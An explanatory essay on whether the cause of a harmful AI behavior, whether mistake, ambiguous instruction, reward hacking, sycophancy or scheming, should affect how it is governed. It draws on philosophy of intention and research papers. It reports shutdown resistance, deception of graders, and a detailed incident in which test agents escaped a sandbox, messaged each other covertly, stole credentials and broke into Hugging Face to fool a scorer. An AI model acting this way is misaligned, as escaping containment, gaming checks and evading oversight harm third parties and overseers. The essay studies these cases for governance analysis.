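# Whether the Mechanism Behind a Harmful AI Behavior Should Change How It Is Governed

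## Behavior, cause and response: what the question asks

AI governance covers the rules, safeguards and penalties that developers, companies, regulators and courts use to deal with actual or potential harm from AI systems. A recurring question is how much the cause of a harm should affect the response. Some people hold that a harm matters less if it came from a quirk of the system's training than if the system, in some sense, meant to do it.

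A behavior's *mechanism* is the process that produced it, including what training rewarded and what the system was computing or reasoning when it acted. A rule or safeguard is *mechanism-blind* if it responds to what a system did or could do, whatever the cause, and *mechanism-sensitive* if the response depends on the cause.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human supervision. The agent deletes all the wholesaler's records on one customer, a hospital, including its orders, agreed prices and delivery instructions, and there is no backup. The example is invented but plausible. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects reports of agents that deleted production databases and users' files. At least five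 explanations would fit the deletion.

### Five causes of one deletion

The agent may have made a mistake, taking one hospital in the database for a duplicate of another with nearly the same name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, defines a mistake as a case where the system's outputs led directly to harm and the system did not know they would. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The plan contrasts mistakes with misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias so well learned that it works like instinct.

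The instruction may instead have been ambiguous. An employee typed "clear out the old hospital account", meaning that the agent should archive it. This time the agent had all the facts about the database and misunderstood only what the employee wanted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which classifies the harms that agents cause when their operators mean well, lists both goals that the agent misinterprets and operators who misspecify what they want. Both descriptions can fit this instruction.

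Reward hacking is scoring well on a training or test measure by a route that its designers did not intend. A coding system can, for instance, delete the tests that its code fails, or exit early and report success. Developers train current AI systems partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program that runs tests. Its score stands in for what the developer wants, but an attempt can score well without achieving that. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether it is a cheat or a real solution. Suppose now that the wholesaler's agent had the job of bringing a nightly data-quality check down to zero errors, a measure much like those used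 in its training. The hospital's records were full of errors, and the agent could remove those errors by emptying the records.

Sycophancy would look different to the employee. The employee remarks that the hospital has surely stopped buying and that its records are clutter. The agent can see an order from last week, but it calls the clean-up a sensible decision and deletes the records. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that involves inaccurate or harmful information. Developers often use people's ratings as the reward in training, so if raters prefer agreement to correction, training will favor agreement. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) therefore classes sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking.

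In the last version, the hospital's file contains complaints about the agent, and a manager is going to read them before deciding whether to replace it. The agent deletes the file and reports routine maintenance. This is scheming, which means covertly pursuing the system's own aims while appearing to comply. Researchers disagree about what counts as scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues require only a misaligned goal and concealment. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents, requires deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. An agent that wiped the file by accident and then invented a disk failure might meet the first definition but would not meet the second. Usage in experiments is looser still. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of this research, some researchers use the word even when they instructed the model to behave harmfully,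 while others reserve it for harmful behavior that nothing in the setup prompted or encouraged.

These causes can overlap. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' list of deceptions includes a coding agent that faked data to make a bug look fixed. The agent said it did this "so you'd stop being angry", so the case could equally be an example of sycophancy. There are also causes beyond these five. For example, an outsider could have planted an instruction in a web page that the agent read, which is known as prompt injection.

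Nobody can infer the cause from the fact that the records are missing. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. If every harmful outcome counted as proof of misalignment, calling a system "misaligned" would no longer explain why it did harm.

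### Causes in training and causes in the moment

Students of animal behavior have long kept apart two questions that both go by the name of "why". One concerns what triggers a behavior here and now, the other how the animal came to have it. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, carry this distinction over to machines, borrowing from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who also asked what a behavior is for and how it evolved. Such explanations do not compete. Learning explains a bird's song and so does the history of its species, and a full understanding takes both. (Rahwan and colleagues keep the word "mechanism" for the trigger; in the wider sense used in debates about governance it includes the learning.)

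The agent made the deletion that cleared the data-quality check because, in many past training attempts, an empty error list had earned a reward however the system produced it. This history doesn't settle what was driving the agent at the moment of the deletion. It may have been acting from habit, deleting rows when errors appeared without considering any grader. It may have been *reward-seeking*, meaning it acted on a representation of what the grader would reward rather than on what the designers wanted. It may even have had a longer-term plan of its own and kept its score high to serve that plan.

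*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what a system pursues, explains why all of these remain possible. It describes systems in terms of "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations inside a system that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, so patterns that produce the same actions gain the same strength. A system that pursues reward will collect it. A system that pursues long-term power will also collect reward, because a poor score could lead the training procedure to change the system before deployment. A loose collection of habits, each tuned to one kind of task, can score as well as either. Which of these training produces then depends on other influences, including habits from the model's earlier training on human text and a possible bias toward simpler or faster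 computations. The strength of these influences is largely conjecture.

The harm in the ambiguous instruction case can also have two causes. The agent misread "clear out", but its training may have rewarded finished jobs and not clarifying questions, a bad incentive that made the misreading likely.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes agents that oversell their work, stop early and say they have finished, or cheat on hard tasks without mentioning it. The post points to poor incentives in training as the cause, especially in the grading of work that is difficult to check. It suggests that in the moment the behavior comes from a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and it doubts that there is any coherent hidden goal. It also warns that the same faulty reinforcement could produce schemers. If that is right,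 one flaw in training could lead both to the causes people find reassuring, such as habit, and to the one they fear most, scheming. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two Anthropic models, on tasks harder and less supervised than most, and the account of what happens inside the models is openly speculative.

Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, often gives investigators their first evidence about the immediate cause of a behavior, though it reveals less about the role of training.

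### What counts as governing

Several parties could respond to the deletion. The developer can retrain the system. The developer or the wholesaler can limit its deployment by removing its permission to delete, keeping it away from live data or withdrawing it altogether. Either can also report the incident so that others can guard against the same failure. The hospital can claim compensation. A regulator can set requirements for every agent of this kind, including those that have never harmed anyone. A criminal court can punish whoever it finds guilty. All of these responses are governing in the broad sense, and each can be mechanism-blind or mechanism-sensitive. A rule that no agent may delete records without a backup is mechanism-blind, while a company policy of correcting a model after a mistake but withdrawing it after evidence of scheming is mechanism-sensitive.

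Shah and colleagues base their plan on sorting risks by cause, because they want to group risks by the measures that would reduce them. Against mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on each action before it takes effect, release in stages, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. They think such ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes outside the plan. Against misalignment, they want better oversight during training and, in case that fails, security measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and restricted access. They add that the groups overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures.

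### Four purposes a cause might serve

Engineers, insurers and prosecutors may all ask why the agent deleted the records, but they would use the answer differently. It could help them repair the system, predict what it will do next, decide who pays, or decide who is to blame. Whether the cause matters may depend on the use. Someone could consistently hold that the developer needs to know the cause and that the hospital's claim should not depend on it.

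Researchers usually want to know the cause of a harmful behavior so that they can fix it. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like scheming, but the model could also have been confused. Either case calls for a response, but the right fixes are very different. The remedy also varies within reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of case, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Developers have to change what they reward if the scoring rule is flawed, but if the rule is reasonable and the system found a loophole in its training environment, they have to close the loophole.

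An experiment on shutdown shows that a diagnosis can lead to a repair and still be in dispute after the repair has worked. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown command in order to finish a task. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar test. It had to work through a series of math problems and hand in the answers at the end, but partway through, a message announced that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. When the researchers had told the model in advance to allow the shutdown, it went straight ahead and asked for the next problem in 84% of 1,000 runs. When a clearer instruction ranked the shutdown above everything else and spelled out how to comply, it did so in every run, even when told that a newer model would replace it.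 The researchers concluded that ambiguity explained the resistance better than a drive to survive.

A commenter objected that the model might well have reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, the new wording fixes one case but leaves the reasoning in place for the next. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, complicates both accounts. Clearer instructions made a difference there too, but clarity alone does not explain why models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message.

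Predicting an AI system's behavior requires knowing more about its cause than repairing it does, because prediction concerns situations that have not arisen yet. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on cognitive patterns, argues that systems with identical behavior in training can behave very differently in use, depending on what drove that behavior. If the wholesaler's agent deletes rows out of habit, it would probably delete more rows. If it cares about the score, it might tamper with the check itself once it had the means. If it has plans of its own, it might act against the people who supervise it. These forecasts are based on arguments about incentives, and experiments are needed to show how well they hold for actual systems.

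The hospital misses its deliveries in all five versions, so the loss is the same size whatever went on inside the agent. But who pays for it does not always depend on the loss alone. In negligence, as Großmann notes, a court judges conduct by what was knowable beforehand, not by how badly things turned out. A developer who had seen the agent empty records in testing is therefore in a different position from one who had no warning, because their knowledge differs. The agent's reasoning on the night may have no bearing on that difference.

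Blame is more personal than payment, since an insurer can pay for a loss without having done anything wrong. The employee who typed a careless sentence could be to blame, and so could a manager who gave an untested agent permission to delete. Whether the agent could also be to blame depends on whether a machine can intend harm, and on what "intend" would mean for a machine.

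## What it means for an AI system to intend a harm

Philosophers use the word "intention" to mean a plan for later, the purpose someone has in acting, or whatever separates doing a thing intentionally from doing it by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is to find what unites these three meanings. In the case of the wholesaler's agent, people would argue mostly about whether it had a purpose in deleting the hospital's records, and if so, what that purpose was.

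### Belief, desire and prediction

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained purpose in terms of desire and belief. A person acts for a reason when she favors actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Someone who opens a window intending to cool the room wants a cooler room and believes that opening the window will cool it. Davidson later found this account incomplete, because people can intend to do something before they have taken any step towards it, when there is no action yet to explain. Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state distinct from desire and belief. Michael Bratman, for instance, stresses that intending something commits a person to it, which even a very strong desire does not. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) still defends the reduction of intention to desire and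 belief. Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, with no separate mental state behind it.

Before applying the accounts based on belief and desire to an AI system, we need to ask whether it has beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett proposes to answer this by looking at what predicts behavior. People can predict some things from their physical makeup, as a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner, and others from their design, as most of us can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. When both strategies are impractical, people can adopt the *intentional stance*. They treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For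 example, they might say that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows it would lose a rook. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior people can predict extensively and reliably in this way is a believer in the full sense.

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that, by Dennett's standard, any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behavior by assuming that it is rational. Dennett himself applies this strategy to thermostats and, half in jest, to lightning. *Intentional Systems* (1971) required even less, only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system should sometimes help to explain and predict what it does.

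The stance allows too many explanations of the deletion. An agent would delete the records whether it wanted to clear the error list, please the employee, or stay in service. Telling these goals apart requires changing the circumstances, and a definition that specifies which change to make.

### A test that uses guaranteed outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends their growth. This definition is *functional*, meaning that it concerns how behavior depends on expected outcomes. It makes no claim about consciousness.

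The formal version uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. The model contains the agent's decision, the chance events, and a utility, which is a number for how good the result is by the agent's own lights. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *setting* is one way the chance events might turn out. Suppose that the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome O in a given setting if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, a range of settings that includes the given one, and another available policy π′ such that:

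expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held (in those settings) as π would have made it

The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes and no narrower range of settings would suffice. Ward and colleagues allow for sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once, none of which would be sufficient alone.

In the version where the wholesaler's agent has to bring the nightly data-quality check down to zero errors, suppose its utility is 10 if the check finds none and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for the work of deleting records. It believes that deletion will clear the check and also make the hospital miss its deliveries. The missed deliveries don't affect its utility, so deleting gives it 9 and leaving the records alone gives it 0. To find out what it intends, we suppose that each outcome in turn is guaranteed and calculate the utility it would get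 from leaving the records alone.

| Guaranteed outcome | Utility of leaving the records alone | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The check finds zero errors | 10 | Yes, since 10 is at least 9 |
| The records are gone | 10 | Yes, since 10 is at least 9 |
| The hospital misses its deliveries | 0 | No, since 0 is less than 9 |

The loss of the records passes the test because, if somebody else removes them, the check finds no errors and the agent is spared the work. The condition about smaller sets excludes the missed deliveries. Guaranteeing both zero errors and missed deliveries would also give 10, but guaranteeing zero errors alone is enough.

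Nobody can directly observe a real system's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition of intent, based on whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. They prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one if the system always makes the best choice whenever an outcome is fixed and switches policy only when it strictly gains. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

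The video game CoinRun illustrates the behavioral test. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the far right. Securing the coin did not change its behavior, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get it.

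With language models, the intervention is usually a sentence added to the prompt. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised chewing an aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to the text's subject, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

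An added sentence can change a model's choice even if the sentence doesn't guarantee any outcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. In the 201 cases analyzed, the model always switched when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or above. Anyone who tests intention by adding a guarantee to a prompt therefore needs to compare its effect with that of other added sentences, to see whether the guarantee itself made the difference.

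### End, means, side effect or nothing at all

A harm can stand in four relations to what an agent is trying to do. It can be the *end*, as it would be if the wholesaler's agent got its 10 points for the hospital's missed deliveries. It can be a *means*, like the loss of the records in the worked example. Ward and colleagues treat means as fully intended, so a robot that succeeds in fetching coffee also intends each step it needed, including resisting attempts to switch it off if that was necessary.

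A harm can also be a foreseen *side effect*. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so by this definition he did not intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition captures only direct intent. Legal thinking and ordinary language can also count side effects as intentional, which makes "the agent did not intend it" a much weaker defense than it sounds. The legal notion of indirect intent covers almost certain side effects, as when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it and knows that the passengers will die. For ordinary language, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after realizing that the water is poisoned. He has no wish to harm the people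 inside, yet he poisons them intentionally.

Finally, the agent may not have *represented* the harm at all. Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know whom he was about to hit. The agent that mistook one hospital for a duplicate of another is in a similar position.

Ward's test does not separate these last two relations, because an agent whose utility ignores missed deliveries will behave the same whether or not it foresees them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove more generally that nobody can infer from a system's behavior alone how much harm it believes its decisions will do. They illustrate the underlying problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models of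 the AI fit everything an observer has seen. If a second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure, one treatment is better under the first model (average utility 0.8 against 0.2) and the other is better under the second (0.8 against 0.4). An observer who has only watched the system in its usual conditions cannot tell which treatment it will choose once the second drug is introduced.

We can learn more about a system that gives some weight to the harm, because its choices should vary with how bad the harm is. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a series of conflicts in which it had to do something harmful or lose an assigned goal. They separately asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to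 build scales of goal importance and harm severity. An additive formula based on the two scales explained over half of the variation in the model's choices on conflicts not used to fit the formula. The model leaned more towards harm as the goal became more important, and less as the harm became more severe. A model that responds in this way is representing the harm and accepting it for the sake of the goal. The evidence covers only one model, and the clearest results come from short prompts that state the harm outright. When the model had to discover the facts in a simulated mailbox, it did harm less often, mostly because many runs never reached a decision.

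### Reward hacking can be deliberate

Reward hacking has no fixed place among these four relations, because the term covers both habitual and reward-seeking behavior. An agent that deletes rows out of habit whenever errors appear may represent neither the score nor the loss of data. A reward-seeking agent deletes them as a means to a good score. If both agents were told that the check would report zero errors whatever they did, the first would still delete the rows, while the second would leave them alone.

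In some reported cases, the harmful behavior looks more like a means to a goal than a habit. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant with a strict time limit that tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of finishing the task. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a larger case, in which the operators of a cybersecurity agent had turned off its safety classifiers to measure its raw ability. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company to try to score higher on the evaluation. The campaign lasted four and a half days, and investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions. By Ward's definition, the agent intended the break-in if it would have left the company alone once it had a top score. Nobody appears to have run that test, but such a long and varied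 campaign is hard to explain as a reflex.

A harmful behavior can be both reward hacking and intentional. The reward-seeking agent and the agent that deletes complaints to avoid replacement both destroy records as a means to an end. The first pursues a measure that people set, while the second pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Some researchers call the first *means-misaligned* and the second *ends-misaligned*.

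A similar distinction applies to sycophancy. When the agent tells the employee that the clean-up is sensible, it may be agreeing out of habit or to win his approval. If it wants his approval, his false belief could be either a means or a side effect. If he would be pleased only as long as he believed that the hospital had stopped buying, his false belief is a means to his approval, and the agent intends it. If he just dislikes contradiction, his false belief does nothing for the agent and is a side effect. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender system earns 1 if the user watches and 0 if not, and it can get the user to watch either by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content. Both policies are optimal, so the system's utility gives it no reason to prefer the harmless one.

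### Treating conduct as intentional, and measuring it

Courts have never been able to look inside minds, and some lawyers think they can deal with machines as they have dealt with people and companies. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. An American court once held a man to the sale of his farm although he claimed to have signed the agreement as a joke, because his conduct would have led a reasonable person to take it seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should *treat* an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and they list five factors:

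- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose its own strategy, beyond what people had told it.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept to its objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it or grow attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can reconstruct why it did what it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people, which justifies a lower threshold.

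They ran two experiments to support the factors of autonomy and persistence. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. The agent often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software license, pairs of agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. These results are good evidence of goal-directed behavior, and the negotiations produced deception that nobody had asked for. But the experiments do not show that an agent intended a particular harm, since building a server harms no one.

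Inducement of reliance, opacity and deployment context are weak evidence of the agent's purposes. Opacity concerns what investigators can find out, and context concerns who might get hurt. The list of factors makes sense as a guide to when somebody should answer for a machine's conduct, but it would be a poor guide to what the machine was trying to do. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors do not establish intent as a metaphysical fact. They add that the same system might meet the threshold in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal case, where they oppose attributing guilt to the machine at all.

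In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring a system's intentionality before anything goes wrong. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions unprompted), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan) and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, which would put it at the second-highest level and might justify requiring a lawyer's approval for key clauses. Developers could also lower a system's score by limiting its memory, planning and access to tools.

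The paper presents the test as a proposal that still needs validation and warns that systems might game it. Averaging the scores is a further weakness, because a system with 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, the same level as the contract assistant, although it anticipates none of the harm it does. The score also describes a system in general, so it can't establish whether a particular harm was intended. A highly "intentional" agent can still mistake one hospital for another. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), is better suited to judging a single event. It proposes an "intention quotient" for reviewing past incidents, and generates counterfactual versions of the event when the original leaves too little evidence.

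### The view that only people intend

Hilbert, a communication scholar, rejects the idea that current machines have intentions of their own. Before a machine-learning system can learn anything, somebody has to choose its objective. Other people then select the training data, decide where to deploy the system, write its prompts, and monitor it after release or fail to. Hilbert distinguishes between goals and intentions, which other writers treat as the same thing. A *goal* is what the objective encodes, and an *intention* is the human act of choosing and endorsing that goal. In these terms, the wholesaler's agent can have goals, but only people can have intentions. If one model supplies the reward for training another, the objective still traces back to a person, though through more steps. This would change only if a system could replace its objective with one that owed nothing to any human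 input, and Hilbert says that no existing system can.

This does not mean that developers intend every output. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face intends the result of each throw, while someone who makes a fair die intends only the odds. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides, whose makers are responsible for the odds they built into it. How much they are to blame depends on how specific their intention was and whether they could foresee the kind of harm that resulted. On this view, reward hacking is a consequence of human choices.

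The best objection from this side to functional definitions is that they are too easy to satisfy. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioral test may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat appears to pass, because it leaves the heating off if something else keeps the room warm. Finding intention in this thin sense does not identify anyone who could answer for a harm, apologize or pay. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin likewise describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. Ward and colleagues can reply that their definition becomes more apt the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, so it applies least well to a thermostat. That is a fair defense of the definition as a tool for prediction, but it does not make passing the test a ground for blame.

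The best reply is that human choices lie behind every output, so pointing to them does not distinguish one output from another. The same developer and the same objective may be behind both the agent that confused two hospitals and the agent that destroyed a file of complaints. A system also does not always pursue the objective that people chose. The CoinRun designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level, which nobody had intended. Hilbert cites Anscombe's point that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. But in the benchmark case, people chose the end and the agent found the means, so that point does not show that they intended the break-in.

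The two sides differ less than they seem to about who should answer for the harm. Gervais and Nay assign the agent's conduct to the people or companies that deploy it, and they worry that if the law ignores machine purposes, each of them will use the machine's autonomy as an excuse. They disagree with Hilbert about whether the machine's own purposes are worth establishing, but Hilbert's position depends on the functional accounts more than Hilbert acknowledges. If responsibility depends partly on foresight, a developer who knows that an agent removes records *in order to* clear a check can foresee more than one who knows only that some records disappeared.

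## The argument that reward hacking and sycophancy matter less

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hilbert uses this break-in as an example. Commentators soon agreed on roughly what had happened, but not on how worrying it was. Some found it less alarming because the agents were only trying to do well on a test. Together, their reasons form a general argument for treating reward hacking and sycophancy more lightly than scheming.

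### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce an attack that uses it. To prove success, the agent submits a *flag*, a piece of secret data from inside the program. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agent off the open internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

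All the agents could reach one shared server, which supplied software packages. During training in May, agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other there, and some used the server to get onto the internet. In early July, their traffic brought it down. OpenAI's security staff found that agents had gained administrator access. The staff closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents had a new way to leave notes and a new way onto the internet.

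On July 10 an agent found the login credentials of several Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copy private data and code, and gain administrator access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

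Two investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, and they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer so that they could fool it, and not, as early accounts said, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for use of the intended flaw, so the agents could have submitted their calculated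 flags and received full marks.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), four patterns of misalignment contributed to the incident. The main one was reward hacking. During training, for example, one agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original into its answer, and received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Such attempts became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The third pattern was unauthorized messaging, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in which models work together through an official tool. Lastly, agents adopted goals from one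 another. One agent initially refrained from running commands on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for that, but ran them after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI reconstructed this explanation afterwards from its training records. It is plausible because the records show that training rewarded this kind of conduct and that the conduct became more common. But a model without those rewards might still have attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". OpenAI also cites the missing safeguards. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

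### Careless testing, cheating or a rogue AI

Many of the best-known reactions came in the first two weeks, before OpenAI and METR had published their findings. The computer scientist Cal Newport saw no "rogue" agent. ExploitGym exists to test hacking, he wrote, so nobody should be surprised when a system that takes the test hacks something. He called the idea that a model might develop malicious intent "nonsensical", given its static architecture. He blamed OpenAI's sloppiness instead, because language models often produce odd plans and the company had let software carry them out without enough supervision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objected to the press coverage. According to ndurner's summary in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, she complained that words like "rogue" wrongly attribute agency to the machine, when the accurate description is faulty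 incentives and a leaky sandbox.

Others, including the security experts Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward, said that the models had simply done as they were told. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes both and replies that ExploitGym's public prompts rule out what the models did. The prompts specify the program to attack and the flaw to use, and success by an unrelated technique does not count. METR later confirmed that the agents' instructions contained this restriction, and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. This explanation is therefore wrong about this case, although it might be right about an agent with vaguer instructions.

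The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and a commentator who posts as "prinz" gave a more careful version of the reassuring view. According to ndurner, they described the models as means-misaligned but not ends-misaligned, because the models had used forbidden methods but had no goal beyond completing their assigned task. Prinz found it mildly reassuring that the models had been loose for days and, as far as anyone then knew, had looked only for test answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, held a similar view. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal" and reports that he saw no sign of scheming.

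The researcher Herbie Bradley drew a more optimistic conclusion. AI safety researchers have long predicted that capable systems will try to preserve themselves, resist correction and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. They call this *instrumental convergence*. Bradley saw none of it here and thought the models had remained *corrigible*, meaning they did not resist people's attempts to correct or stop them. He added that developers had already dealt with smaller versions of the problem, such as models that cheat on coding tests, and he expected them to patch new versions as they appeared.

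Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes much of this. The test invited hacking, OpenAI had removed guardrails, and AI systems had been cheating on benchmarks for years. But the post says of a system that only did what it was told, "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" Its example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys the world to do so, without hating anyone or abandoning its assignment. A reader who commented on Newport's article made the same objection, saying that extreme danger did not require malicious intent.

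Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed after the investigation than before it. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents that broke out separately and looked for answers. Instead, she found hundreds of agents cooperating on long projects to deceive a scorer, some of them to the detriment of their own tasks. Her personal view was that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

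### The argument in five steps

None of the people who found the incident reassuring set out a complete argument for governing reward hacking more lightly. Newport, for one, called OpenAI reckless, which is hardly a plea for looser rules. But their points fit together as follows:

1. The harmful behavior came from incentives in training, not from aims of the system's own.
2. Behavior of this kind stays near the task and does not adapt to evade correction.
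3. It does less harm than scheming would.
4. Developers can identify its cause and repair it.
5. So it warrants lighter governance than scheming does.

The argument applies equally to sycophancy. A chatbot flatters its users because people rated flattery highly in training. It flatters one user at a time, within the conversation, and the developer can change the ratings and retrain it.

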